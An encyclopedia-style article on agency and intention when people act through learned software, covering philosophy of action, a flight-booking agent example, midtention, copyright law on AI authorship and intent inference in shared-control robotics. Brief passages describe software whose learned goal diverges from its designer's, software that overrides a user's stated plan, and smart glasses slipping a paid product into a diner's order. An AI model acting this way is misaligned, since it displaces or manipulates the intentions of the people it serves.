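# Agency and intention in combined human-machine systems

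## The question and the terms it uses

Agency and intention in combined human-machine systems is a topic in the philosophy of action, which asks what it is to do something on purpose. It concerns people who get things done through machines that learned their behaviour from data or rewards. A combined system is one or more people together with such a machine, considered as a unit. Many standard examples in the field involve nothing more complicated than a light switch or a water pump, and it is not obvious how far the concepts apply to combined systems.

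A traveller tells a software agent to book "a sensible flight to Lisbon for under €300". The software searches, compares options, and pays for a non-refundable night flight with a long stopover. The traveller fixed a destination, a price limit and a vague standard, but left everything else open, including stopovers. This is therefore a *delegated decision*, meaning a choice that a person hands to a machine with a goal or instruction but without settling the details. Whose choice was the stopover?

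It was not hers in any obvious sense, and the people who built the software probably did not choose it either. The designer of a *learning machine* chooses an objective (a score for how well the system is doing), the data or practice tasks, and a training method that adjusts the system to raise the score. Training determines the rest. A language model's basic objective is to predict the next fragment of a text. The training method compares the model's prediction with the fragment that came next, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, a very large collection of internal numbers, to make the right fragment a little more probable. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) describes the finished model as turning an input into probabilities over possible next fragments and then usually drawing one at random according to those probabilities, which is why the same request can produce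 different answers. Designers can also use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Nobody has to write a line about stopovers. The outcome that the trained system pursues is its *learned goal*, which may differ from the one the designer meant. A system that earned its rewards mostly by staying under price limits might end up giving nearly all the weight to price.

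"Whose choice was it?" also combines several questions. Did the machine extend the traveller's intention, so that the stopover was part of what she set out to do? Do she and the software together form an agent, so that the choice belongs to the pair? If the booking is a bad one, is it bad by her standard, the designer's, or the machine's own? Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A hammer extends a carpenter's intention, but nobody supposes that the two together form a further agent. A ticket can be wrong by the traveller's standard even if the software is no more an agent than the hammer is.

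### Intention and intentionality

An *intention* is a commitment to a course of action that guides planning and conduct. This commitment distinguishes it from a wish. A traveller may want both to see Lisbon and to stay at home and save the money. Once she intends to go, she treats the matter as settled and starts asking for leave and looking up fares. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention around this planning role.

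The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention. The traveller intends to be in Lisbon in May; she opens the app with the intention of getting a ticket; and she types her request intentionally. Most philosophers now take intention to be a mental state and use it to explain the other two forms. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe, who did much to found the modern debate in the 1950s, hold instead that someone who intends to visit Lisbon is already in the process of doing so, however feebly. A standard worry is that a person can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, though it is hard to say what she could be doing about it today. The dispute affects what one would look for in a machine. If intentions are mental states, one must either find a state in the software that plays the same role or conclude that only the traveller has intentions.

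Anscombe also illustrated how intentions differ from beliefs with an example that Thompson (1998) retells in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*. A shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes in. If list and basket disagree, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper has to change what is in the basket. The traveller's request works like the shopper's list. If the software had bought a ticket to Porto, the mistake would be in the ticket, not the request. But her request does not mention stopovers, so comparing it with the ticket reveals no mismatch, although she is quite sure that something has gone wrong.

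Part of the trouble comes from putting wants into words. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, notes that people often cannot say what they want without being more specific than they meant to be, such as a customer who orders baked beans and has to tell the waiter how many. The €300 is somewhat similar, since perhaps she would happily have paid €320 for a direct flight, but she named a number and now it counts. "Sensible" has the opposite problem, because it covers much of what she cares about but specifies almost none of it.

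A person can apparently do something intentionally without intending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a case of Anscombe's in which a man works a pump for pay, discovers that the water is poisoned, and keeps pumping. He has no wish to harm the people in the house, but he poisons them intentionally because he foresees the result and carries on. The traveller did not foresee the stopover, so this reasoning does not show that she booked it intentionally. It would come closer to applying if she had known that every cheap flight to Lisbon that week had a stopover.

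*Intentionality* is the property of being about something, and is distinct from intention. Her intention to fly to Lisbon has this property, but so do her belief that Lisbon is in Portugal, the sentence she typed, and a map of the city, and the last three are not commitments to do anything. Most of the confusion comes from the adjective "intentional". An "intentional action" is something a person does on purpose, while Dennett's "intentional system", discussed below, is named for intentionality.

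### What it takes to be an agent

*Agency* is the capacity to act. The standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces to Anscombe and Donald Davidson, explains it through intentional action. On this account, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Suppose you turn on the light and so alert a burglar you didn't know was there. Turning on the light and alerting the burglar are the same event. Because you meant to turn on the light, alerting the burglar is also something you did, though not intentionally.

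The account also ties acting intentionally to acting for reasons. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises Anscombe as holding that intentional actions are those to which a particular sense of the question "Why?" applies. Davidson took the agent's main reason to consist of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that this action is of that kind. Together, the attitude and belief have to make sense of the action and cause it in the right way. In a well-known counterexample, a nephew driving off to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew's intention led to the death he wanted, but he did not kill his uncle intentionally.

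The burglar case probably doesn't settle whether the traveller booked the Lisbon stopover. It suggests that she did so unintentionally, because she intentionally got a flight booked and that flight had a stopover. But only a wire connects the finger to the light bulb, whereas the software compared a lot of flights and selected this one between her request and the payment. If a human travel agent had done the comparing, we would readily call the stopover his doing. The question is whether the software is more like the wire or the travel agent.

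Davidson's version of the account is demanding because it explains action by beliefs, desires and intentions, and philosophers who regard these as real inner states find it far from obvious that any artificial system has them. Some less demanding accounts also exclude machines. Barandiaran and colleagues' notion of "minimal agency", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, requires no mental representations, and bacteria qualify. But it requires that a system maintain itself through metabolism, so a booking program does not qualify.

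AI researchers use the word much more cheaply. In their sense an agent is a system that maps inputs to actions in pursuit of a goal. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, quote the leading textbook, by Russell and Norvig, in which a rational agent selects the action that it can expect to do best on its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what its designers built in. Chan and colleagues treat agency of this kind as a matter of degree, and name four features that raise it:

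- underspecification, meaning how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
- directness of impact, meaning how far its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness, meaning how far it behaves as if its makers had built or trained it for some measurable objective;
- long-term planning, meaning how far its decisions depend on one another over time.

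The booking agent scores high on the first two because it worked out the route by itself and paid without asking. Chan and colleagues adopted the vocabulary partly to counter the idea that developers fully control what their systems do, and they insist that using it does not shift responsibility from people to software.

Fourie reports a definition by the philosopher Christian List that falls somewhere in the middle. For List, an agent needs some inner representation of the world, inner states that set its aims, and the ability to act on its surroundings based on both. He means this to cover firms and courts as well as people. Whether it covers the booking software depends on whether anything inside the software really represents Lisbon.

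### Original and derived intentionality

The program must contain something that corresponds to Lisbon, if only a string of letters or a pattern of numbers. John Searle argues that this is not enough for understanding. His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) describes a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a locked room and following English rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. He has everything that a program could give a computer, so Searle concludes that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

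On this view, computers have *derived intentionality*, which is aboutness that depends on people using or interpreting a thing in a certain way. Words on a page have it too. *Original* (or intrinsic) intentionality doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, and Searle credits human and animal minds with it. He notes that people constantly talk as if automatic doors and thermostats knew things. He considers this talk natural but metaphorical, and explains it by saying that "our tools are extensions of our purposes".

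One reply to Searle that bears directly on combined systems is that even if the man does not understand Chinese, the man together with his rulebook and scratch paper does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese. A defender of the reply can say that the man now contains two subsystems, one of which understands Chinese, but Searle thinks this assumes the conclusion. Keshet applies Searle's argument to language models, which learn relations among words but, he argues, do not grasp what the words refer to.

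Dennett describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. You can work from its physics. You can ignore the physics and assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. Or you can treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett calls this third strategy the *intentional stance*, and it is often the only practical way to play against a chess computer. You expect the machine to leave your knight alone because you assume it knows that taking the knight would cost it a rook. Dennett argues that attributing beliefs and goals to a system is justified when doing so yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour, and that any such system is a believer in the fullest sense.

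Dennett considers the objection that his account is too generous because it would make a lectern a rational agent whose one desire is to stay where it is. He excludes the lectern because attributing a desire to it adds nothing to what anyone could already predict. He credits a harder objection to Robert Nozick. If Martians were so good at physics that they could predict every human movement without mentioning beliefs, people might seem to be believers only in the eyes of less clever observers. Dennett replies that Martians who tracked only the movements would miss a pattern that is really there, since someone can order 500 shares of General Motors through endlessly many different movements of fingers and vocal cords, with the same effect on the market. Whether the intentional stance succeeds is therefore an objective fact, even though taking it up is optional.

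He also concedes that a simple thermostat barely qualifies. Its "belief" concerns the boiler only because someone connected it to one, and the same device could regulate the water level in a tank. Each added ability, such as sight, hearing, some knowledge of geography or the means to buy its own fuel, makes it harder to attach the device to anything else. By this measure, a booking agent that reads fares, calendars and plain English is very different from the thermostat, though how different is debatable.

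Dennett has gone further and attacked the idea of original intentionality itself. If natural selection built people in roughly the way that engineers build clocks, then human aboutness might be derived as well. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) finds four separate claims in that attack, among them that humans have only derived intentionality and that there is no distinction between the two kinds, and argues that he fails to establish any of them for the contents of thoughts. (Those two claims are also awkward to hold together.)

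If Searle is right, the traveller's booking software wants nothing, and any purpose the stopover served came from a person. If Dennett is right, and "it wants the lowest fare" predicts what the software will book next month, then the software has that goal in the only sense there is, even if neither the traveller nor the designer ever had it. A single booking can't show whether it has that goal, because several different goals would have produced the same ticket.

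### Malfunction, blunder and blame

*Normativity* means being subject to standards of correctness, and it comes in grades. A thermostat that keeps the boiler running in a hot room has malfunctioned. Keshet similarly says that a thermometer showing the wrong temperature is faulty, whereas a person who thinks she sees a dog in an empty yard is mistaken.

A chess player can blunder away her queen without any malfunction in her brain or body, and a chess computer can make a terrible move while running exactly as its makers built it to. A blunder requires a goal and a better option that was available at the time.

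Blame also presupposes *answerability*, the standing of an agent whom others can ask for reasons and hold to its commitments. We blame a person who deliberately deceives someone, but not normally one who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Keshet distinguishes moral responsibility from the "thin" normativity of anything whose outputs people can assess, and attributes only the thin kind to language models. His argument assumes that real commitment requires original intentionality, a premise Dennett disputes. Legal liability is a separate matter because, as Fourie notes, an entity's actions can have legal consequences even if it is not a moral agent.

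The Lisbon booking is hard to describe as a malfunction, because the flight goes to Lisbon and costs less than €300. It may well be a blunder, but that depends on the goal. It looks like one if the goal is what the traveller meant by "sensible". If training left the software with the goal of finding the lowest fare, a night flight with a long stopover might be an excellent move. If she types "why did you book this?", she will probably get a fluent answer, but that leaves open whether the answer gives a reason the software acted on or is just more text. If it is just more text, and neither she nor the designer chose the stopover, then perhaps someone ought to be responsible for her bad night although nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*.

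## What it would mean to augment an intention

When the traveller sent her request, she had decided on little more than a destination and a price limit. Michael Bratman would still consider her intention sound. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that people have too little time to think, and know too little about the future, to plan everything at once, so they settle the main points and leave the rest for later. Their intentions are *partial plans*. Someone can firmly intend to spend a week in Lisbon before thinking about airlines.

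A partial plan still guides a person's thought and action in three ways. It sets problems, because a person who intends to be in Lisbon has to find a way to get there. It rules out options, so if she also intends to be at work until Friday evening, she won't seriously consider a Thursday flight. It also leads her to keep trying, so when one flight sells out she looks for another. Bratman uses these three roles to separate what people intend from what they merely expect to happen. By that measure, the traveller did not intend the stopover. She never looked for a way to get one, she would not have turned down a direct flight for lacking one, and if the software had failed to find one, she would not have asked it to try again.

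In *The Phenomenology of Action* (2008), Elisabeth Pacherie uses three levels of intention to describe how a plan turns into movement. A *distal intention* is a plan formed ahead of time, often in general terms. A *proximal intention* applies that plan to the present situation. A *motor intention* specifies the movements in fine detail, mostly without the person noticing.

If the traveller had booked for herself, her distal intention to be in Lisbon in May would have led to a proximal intention to buy a particular flight on the screen. That intention would have led to the motor intention that moved her thumb to the button. A power drill mostly saves work at the motor level. The booking agent takes over at the proximal level, where it fits a general plan to the actual fares. The traveller's only proximal intention is to type a sentence and send it. Unless the software has intentions, nobody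 had a proximal intention to buy the night flight.

### Five kinds of help

A machine might carry out an intention, remember it, fill in its details, suggest it or correct it. *Carrying out* is the easy case. The traveller picks a flight, and the software enters her passport number and pays. The software settles some details she never thinks about, such as the order in which it fills in the boxes, but her muscles do the same when she types, so the intention stays hers. If the software buys a ticket to Porto by mistake, it has failed to carry out her intention but has not given her a new one.

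Software that *remembers* an intention can act on it after the person has dropped it. Suppose she decides in January to book as soon as the fare drops below €300, and the software watches prices until March. Some philosophers would count this stored intention as part of her mind. But in Bratman's account, intentions are stable only until people find a good reason to reconsider them, and the friend she meant to visit may have moved away in February. If she has dropped the plan and forgotten about the software, it will still buy the ticket when the fare falls in March.

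The original booking is a case of *filling in details*, and a lot depends on how the machine does it. The traveller's other plans limit which flights would suit her. Perhaps she has a meeting on the morning she lands, or is bringing a small child. If she had done the search herself, she would have ruled out the night flight for that reason before comparing prices. Software that has this information, and gives it the weight she would, continues her plan roughly as she would have. Software that has learned to favour low fares applies a different standard, so it replaces part of what she was trying to do as well as filling in the detail.

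Programmers who use coding agents face this problem daily. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, analysed blog posts, technical write-ups and a recorded session by four prominent early adopters from 2025. All four settled the purpose, constraints and criteria for success before handing anything over. Their agents could draft specifications and brainstorm alternatives, but had no authority to decide. Four experts who write about their methods are hardly typical users, and a 2026 survey by Ververs and colleagues found agents much more involved, though still in supporting roles. The experts' habit still makes sense on Bratman's picture, because they leave the plan incomplete but write down constraints that would otherwise have stayed in their heads.

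*Suggesting* leaves the decision with the person, at least formally. If the software shows the traveller three flights and she picks one, she forms the proximal intention herself, although much depends on what the software left off the list. Suggestions can also change the distal intention. A message that Porto is €120 cheaper that week might lead her to go there instead. That intention would be as much her own as one formed after talking to a friend, but the software would have replaced her original intention rather than helped her carry it out.

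As for *correcting*, suppose she types 5 June although her leave starts on 5 May. Software that detects the clash with her calendar and changes the month makes her request match her intention. But if she means to go in June, and the software moves the trip to May because fares are lower, it overrides her. She types the same request in both cases, so a program that corrects without asking will sometimes override people, although its makers meant it only to fix mistakes.

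### Midtention

So far the traveller has had a fairly definite intention, which the machine either served or displaced. But often an intention is still taking shape while the machine is at work. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) begins with a conference speaker giving his opinion of the philosopher Gilles Deleuze. He says that Deleuze is inspiring but the writing is too … and gets stuck. A colleague offers "abstruse," and the speaker agrees and carries on. He already held that opinion, and "abstruse" was the word he wanted but couldn't produce, so he made it his own by accepting it.

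The word can also come from a language model. When the authors gave ChatGPT the start of the sentence, it answered "dense and abstract for some readers", but they expect that a model tuned to a person's own papers and messages could come up with "abstruse". They call this process *midtention*, a term Barandiaran introduced in an earlier paper with Almendros. Their definition involves an agent X, a generative system Y and a product Z, such as a text or a drawing. Midtention occurs when Y's interventions become "constitutive of the intentional generation of Z by X" and X keeps some sense of agency or authorship over Z.

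The definition involves two loops. In one, a writer writes, looks at what she has written, and revises. In the other, the machine feeds each new fragment of its output back in as input. The machine augments her intention only if its fragments enter her loop and she takes them up as part of what she is making, so running the two loops side by side is not enough.

Such cases vary along two dimensions. *Width* is how much the machine takes into account. It ranges from the last word typed, through the sentence, the whole text and the documents the writer has gathered for it, to everything she has ever written and read. *Depth* is how fine-grained the exchange is. At the coarse end, a person asks for a whole picture or paragraph and gets it, which the authors classify as conversation. At the fine end, they imagine devices that exchange signals with the brain. Midtention lies in between, at the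 scale of single words, notes and pen strokes. This depth doesn't require a machine, since jazz musicians reach it with one another when they improvise together.

On this scale the Lisbon booking is a short conversation rather than midtention, because the traveller sent a complete request and got back a complete purchase. It would have been midtention if the software had been finishing her sentence as she typed and had offered "€300" just as she was wondering what to put. She would have adopted the number as her own, as the speaker did with "abstruse", and the software would then have treated it as her limit.

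Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo want a new category because they think the existing ones fit generative AI badly. Theories of extended cognition, on which notebooks and tools can form part of someone's thinking, mostly assume that all the purposeful contributions come from the person. Even a potter's clay influences what she makes only by responding to her hands. A "smart" tennis racket that adjusts the player's stroke is already hard to reconcile with this assumption. They compare generative AI to clay that anticipates the potter's movements and starts to shape itself, which makes it more like a colleague than a tool. But theories of social cognition require a partner that is an agent in its own right, and they deny that a language model is one.

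In their terms, the system's output is *purpose-structured* because the system was trained on an enormous amount of purposeful human work, but the system itself is not purposeful. They imagine software that lays out a city's road signs after training on traffic data. Like a stop sign, the software has only derived intentionality, but it can produce new things that also have derived intentionality. Anyone who sides with Dennett will find the line between purposeful and purpose-structured harder to draw.

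The paper's discussion of risks raises another difficulty. X needs only some sense of authorship, and people can have that for bad reasons. They may adopt a suggestion because it is what they were about to say, but also out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work would be worse. In one example, a diner who is having fish on a hot day starts to ask for a fresh white wine, and his smart glasses whisper "Txakoli Generative". He had overlooked it on the list and might have chosen it if he had noticed it. The same might be true of two other wines there, but the maker of this one had paid for the promotion.

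"I would have chosen that myself" is therefore a poor test of whether a suggestion served someone's intention, because it can be true of three different wines. The reason for making that suggestion rather than another matters more. The colleague was looking for the speaker's word, whereas the glasses added a product to the diner's order because someone had paid to promote it. Yet the diner fits the definition of midtention about as well as the speaker does. The concept describes how closely a person's activity and a machine's are interwoven, but not whether the machine has extended the person's intention or replaced it.

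The authors recognise that more width does not remove the problem. A company can tune a system to everything a person has written and also to its own commercial aims, and she will usually have no way of checking. The authors also fear that people will lose creative skills, much as calculators weakened mental arithmetic, though they add that a writer can react against the machine's suggestions. Their worry about planning bears directly on Bratman, who thinks much of the purpose of intentions is to hold later plans in place. If software makes it easy to renegotiate every arrangement at any moment, earlier intentions will do this less effectively.

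### The objection from practical knowledge

The speaker knew what he was saying when he said "abstruse". The traveller had to open her email to find out what she had bought. Anscombe's work supplies an argument that this difference is decisive:

1. A person does something intentionally only if she knows, without observing herself, that she is doing it and why.
2. Someone who uses an opaque machine finds out what it did by looking at the result.
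3. So she does not do the machine's part intentionally.

Anscombe calls the knowledge in the first premise *practical knowledge*. Zhang and Varshney illustrate it in *Conceptualizing Agency* with a man sketching a robot. If someone asks why he is moving his pencil, he can say at once that he is drawing a robot, without watching his hand to find out. But if he has an AI tool draw the robot's arm and someone asks why he shaded it that way, he can only say that the AI rendered it like that. Watercolour can surprise a painter too, but the painter can explain a blurred edge by his technique.

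A more transparent tool would not necessarily help. Zhang and Varshney use a distinction, drawn by the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, between systems too complex to follow and systems that people could follow without finding anything they would recognise as a reason. When people ask a man why he drew a line, they don't want a description of the nerve impulses in his arm, and a full account of the tool's calculations would be just as unhelpful.

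People who work together also often lack practical knowledge of the whole. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know why he is doing it, but he can refer the question to the captain. Zhang and Varshney, following the philosopher Ben Laurence, hold that this kind of deference keeps his action intentional. They argue that nobody can defer to an AI tool in the same way, because it is not conscious and understands nothing about the aim. This is the most contestable step in their paper, because it assumes that only a conscious being could hold the missing reason. They say their claim that AI cannot be a genuine "other" needs stronger theoretical support.

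The first premise is also open to dispute. Davidson imagined a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten carbon copies at once, without knowing whether the pressure is reaching the tenth sheet. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally, although he would have to look to find out. A defender of Anscombe can answer that the man does know what he is doing, and only has to check how well it is going.

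Anscombe also discussed a case much closer to the booking. A man directs a building project purely by giving orders, without seeing the site or getting any reports. She grants him practical knowledge of what is going on there, though she notes that he would need a superhuman imagination and would have to settle everything in the right order. A person can therefore have practical knowledge of work that others carry out. The man knows what is happening because his orders determine it, provided the builders follow them. The traveller's order determined the destination and the price limit, so if the software is reliable, she can know those in the same way. She had to look to find out about the stopover because her order did not determine it.

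On this basis, one can reply to the objection that the traveller knew she was getting a flight to Lisbon booked, so she acted intentionally under that general description, whatever we say about the stopover. People rarely intend every detail of what they do, and a man who shades an arm by hand doesn't intend the exact position of each stroke. This seems right, so the objection can't show that the result as a whole was unintended. But the reply doesn't show that she intended the details, and it gets weaker as the description gets vaguer. If she had written "do something nice with my €300", almost any purchase would have fitted, and she would have known little more about what she was doing than that she was spending money.

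The word "sensible" is also a problem, because she can't tell whether a night flight with a long stopover counts as sensible until she sees the ticket. If it does, she got what she intended, plus a detail she didn't intend. If it doesn't, she failed to get what she intended, and the booking succeeded only under a less specific description, such as "a cheap flight to Lisbon".

Another reply is that she makes the stopover part of her intention when she reads the confirmation, thinks "fine", and accepts it. But it is hard to see how accepting it later could change what she intended earlier. Someone who knocks over a vase by accident and is then glad to be rid of it has still knocked it over by accident. Her "fine" may also mean only that she is stuck with the stopover, since the ticket is non-refundable.

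Once she endorses the choice of ticket, she intends to travel by that route, though she never intended to buy the ticket. The stopover begins to play Bratman's three roles. She considers where she will sleep, turns down a dinner that evening, and looks for another connection if the airline cancels hers.

If the person still has something left to do, she can endorse the machine's contribution before the action is complete. The speaker accepted "abstruse" before he asserted the sentence, so the assertion was his. The man drawing the robot can look at the shaded arm, decide to keep it because it looks suitably heavy, and hand in the drawing. Although he still can't say why the tool shaded the arm that way, he can say why he handed in the drawing, and he did that intentionally, shading included. The traveller would have been in the same position if the software had shown her the flight and waited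 for her to confirm.

### The Copyright Office's test

American copyright law has had to answer a closely related question, because it protects only human expression, and people now apply to register pictures they produced by describing what they wanted. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that a prompt alone does not make its writer an author of the output, at least with the technology generally available in January 2025. Copyright does not protect ideas, and the Office regards a prompt as instructions that convey ideas, finding that the system largely determines how to express them. The Office's test is whether a human had enough control over the expressive elements of the result.

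To illustrate this, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a professional photo of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and added a long list of specifications about fog, lighting and focus. The picture included the glasses and the pipe, but not the "highly detailed wood". The prompt did not mention the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the system filled these in. It also gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat.

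Some commenters argued to the Office that persistence should count, since a user may revise a prompt hundreds of times before the picture matches what she had in mind. The Office compares this to re-rolling dice, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. Others relied on "authorship by adoption", which is roughly the legal version of the endorsement reply. It goes back to a 1951 case about engravings of old paintings, in which the court remarked that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder into making an unplanned variation could adopt it as his own. The Office says adoption alone is not enough. The law professor Daniel Gervais had pointed out to it that if he goes to a gallery looking for a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one, he does not become its author.

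Chance alone doesn't rule out authorship. Jackson Pollock did not decide where every drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours and layers and made the movements himself. A nature photographer who leaves a camera in place has chosen the angle and the exposure. The U.S. Copyright Office also cites a court ruling that people who hire someone else to execute their work can claim authorship if the execution is "rote or mechanical transcription". This is close to the case of Anscombe's builder, whose orders left nothing for anyone else to decide.

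Copyright covers a person's own text or drawing if it remains perceptible in the output. It also covers a person's creative arrangement or modification of the machine's output. By the time of the report, the Office had registered hundreds of works that included AI-generated material, limiting each registration to the human contribution.

The Copyright Office's test is narrower than the question about intention. Someone who asks for a picture of a cat with a pipe and gets one has intentionally had the picture made, under that general description. This does not entitle her to copyright, because the description is an idea and copyright does not protect ideas. The Office's reasoning therefore supports the view that the details the machine adds are not the user's, but it is not evidence that the picture fails to carry out her intention. Similarly, the man with the robot endorses the drawing and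 hands it in intentionally, including the shaded arm, but this does not make him the author of the shading.

Courts have so far confirmed only the simplest part of this. Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026) recounts that a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that a machine cannot be an author. Computer scientist Stephen Thaler had brought the case over an image for which he claimed no human contribution, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026. The appeals court expressly did not decide how much human direction is enough. According to The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little*, a Munich court refused protection for AI-generated images that it found too generic, but allowed that substantial human input could change the answer.

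*Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case in Colorado, should test the Office's view of prompts more directly. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to produce a picture with the image generator Midjourney, then refined it in Photoshop. He accuses the Office of a double standard, since photographers get copyright even when luck plays a part in the picture. The government answers that his prompts were ideas, that Midjourney determined how they were expressed, and that he could have registered his Photoshop work if he had disclaimed the rest. Both sides have asked for a judgment without a trial. *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) still described the case as pending on 25 November 2026.

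Ankit Sahni, who sued in May 2026, may have a stronger claim. He had software render his photograph of a sunset over a building in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, and both the photograph and the style he chose are visible in the finished picture. The Office refused to register the picture because the software had generated its expressive elements. Sahni argues that the Office applied a blanket rule without looking at the facts of his case, so a win might only oblige it to look more closely. As Mondaq notes, it is unclear what the Office would want him to disclaim.

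## How intention is inferred and measured from behaviour

Someone who steers a wheelchair-mounted robot arm with a joystick normally doesn't say what she wants to do, so software meant to help her has to infer this from how she moves the stick. People who watch a machine at work have the reverse problem of inferring the machine's goal. In both cases the evidence is behaviour, and the same behaviour often fits more than one intention.

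### Guessing a goal from a movement

A joystick is a clumsy way to control a robot arm with many joints. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, had 18 people move objects with such an arm, and the users had to keep switching between horizontal and vertical movement modes. Shared control lets software take over part of the steering. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) divides the job into estimating what the user intends, planning a route, and combining the plan with the user's commands. The "intent" that roboticists estimate is usually an object the person may be reaching for. That is less than an intention in Bratman's sense, though someone reaching for a cup normally does intend to pick it up.

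One way to make the estimate is *Bayesian inference*, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in:

P(goal | movement) ∝ P(movement | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability that she wants a certain object, given how she has just moved. P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability of that goal before she moved. P(movement | goal) is the *likelihood*, the probability of that movement if that were her goal. ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results to add up to 1.

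Estimating how likely a movement is, given a particular goal, requires a model of how people act. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) based their model on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal that would explain a person's behaviour. Researchers commonly assume that people mostly take efficient routes, so they treat a movement as exponentially less likely the more effort it would waste.

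Suppose there are two cups on the table. The arm starts in a direction that wastes one unit of effort if she wants the first cup and three units if she wants the second. The likelihoods are proportional to e^−1, about 0.37, and e^−3, about 0.05. If the priors are equal, they cancel out, and the probability that she wants the first cup is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.05), or about 0.88, which leaves about 0.12 for the second.

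The result depends a good deal on the priors. If she has taken the second cup on nine mornings out of ten, and the software uses this as its prior, the same movement gives the first cup a probability of only 0.45. Such a prior reflects her habits, but people can intend to break a habit. When she decides to use the first cup, her movement will have to indicate it more clearly for the software to infer her intention correctly.

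Once the software has a most probable goal, it can blend its own command with hers:

u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_machine

Here u is the command that reaches the arm, and α is the machine's share of control, from 0 to 1. Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that α should depend on how confident the machine is in its prediction. The simplest version sets α to the probability of the most likely goal, here 0.88. If she did want the first cup, the arm moves to it smoothly even if her hand is unsteady.

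Suppose she wanted the second cup, which stands on the right, and started out to the left only to get around a vase. She pushes the stick fully to the right (+1), while the software commands a full move to the left (−1). The result is 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × (−1) = −0.76, so the arm moves left at about three quarters of full speed.

She can still correct it, because her push is new evidence. If the push favours the second cup as strongly as her first movement favoured the first, it brings the probabilities back to even, and another like it raises the second cup's probability to 0.88. This only works if the software uses her joystick input as evidence. If it uses the path of the arm instead, it will count its own push to the left as evidence that she wants the left-hand cup. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, list this kind of loop between prediction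 and user behaviour among the challenges for the field.

Blending can also produce a movement that nobody wanted. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that a safe human command and a safe machine command can combine into an unsafe one. If a wheelchair user steers to the left of a pillar and the software steers to the right, an even blend takes them straight into it. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) describes an alternative it calls *policy shaping*, which avoids averaging by having the software take the person's input into account and then issue the only command. The person's movements then become information for the software, and she no longer directly controls any of the motion.

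A worse failure occurs when the person's goal is missing from the software's list. The probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1, so if she is reaching for a jug and the list contains only cups, the cups receive all the probability. Belsare and colleagues tested a similar case by putting the target behind two other objects and giving one version of their software a list of only those two. This software measured confidence with a weighted score, combining agreement with the user's command and closeness to the object, rather than with Bayesian probabilities. It always assigned high confidence to one of the wrong objects. Users rated their frustration at 5.28 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.61 when they had no help. One thought the task was impossible and complained that the robot was stuck in an infinite loop. Success was possible only because the researchers had capped α at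 0.8, which left users a fifth of the control.

The same researchers got much better results from a version that used a camera on the robot's wrist to build its own list of objects. Frustration fell to 2.11, and most users preferred this version for that task. However, three of the 18 users preferred to work without help in every task, including one where the software had a perfect list.

Other systems try to detect when the guess is wrong. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) proposes returning control to the person when even the most likely goal explains her input poorly. *BlenDAgger* (2026) returns control when her commands diverge from the predicted ones, when the software is uncertain, or when she pushes hard. Users usually cannot see this reasoning. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) describes displays that show it by drawing a box around each object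 the robot is considering, with a confidence score.

### Help for someone whose goal is uncertain

Most of these systems first select a goal and then move toward it. Javdani (2017) argues that a robot can help usefully before identifying the goal. For example, if both cups the user might want are at the far end of the table, it can start moving the arm in that direction. He also notes that people often couldn't state their goal precisely if asked, because the places to put something down and the sizes of a bite of food vary continuously.

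Assistance games, an approach associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues, build this uncertainty into the machine's objective. The person and the machine receive the same payoff, which depends on how well things go by the person's own goal. Only the person knows this goal. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and learns more from what the person does. It therefore has a reason to wait or ask when acting on its best guess would be too risky.

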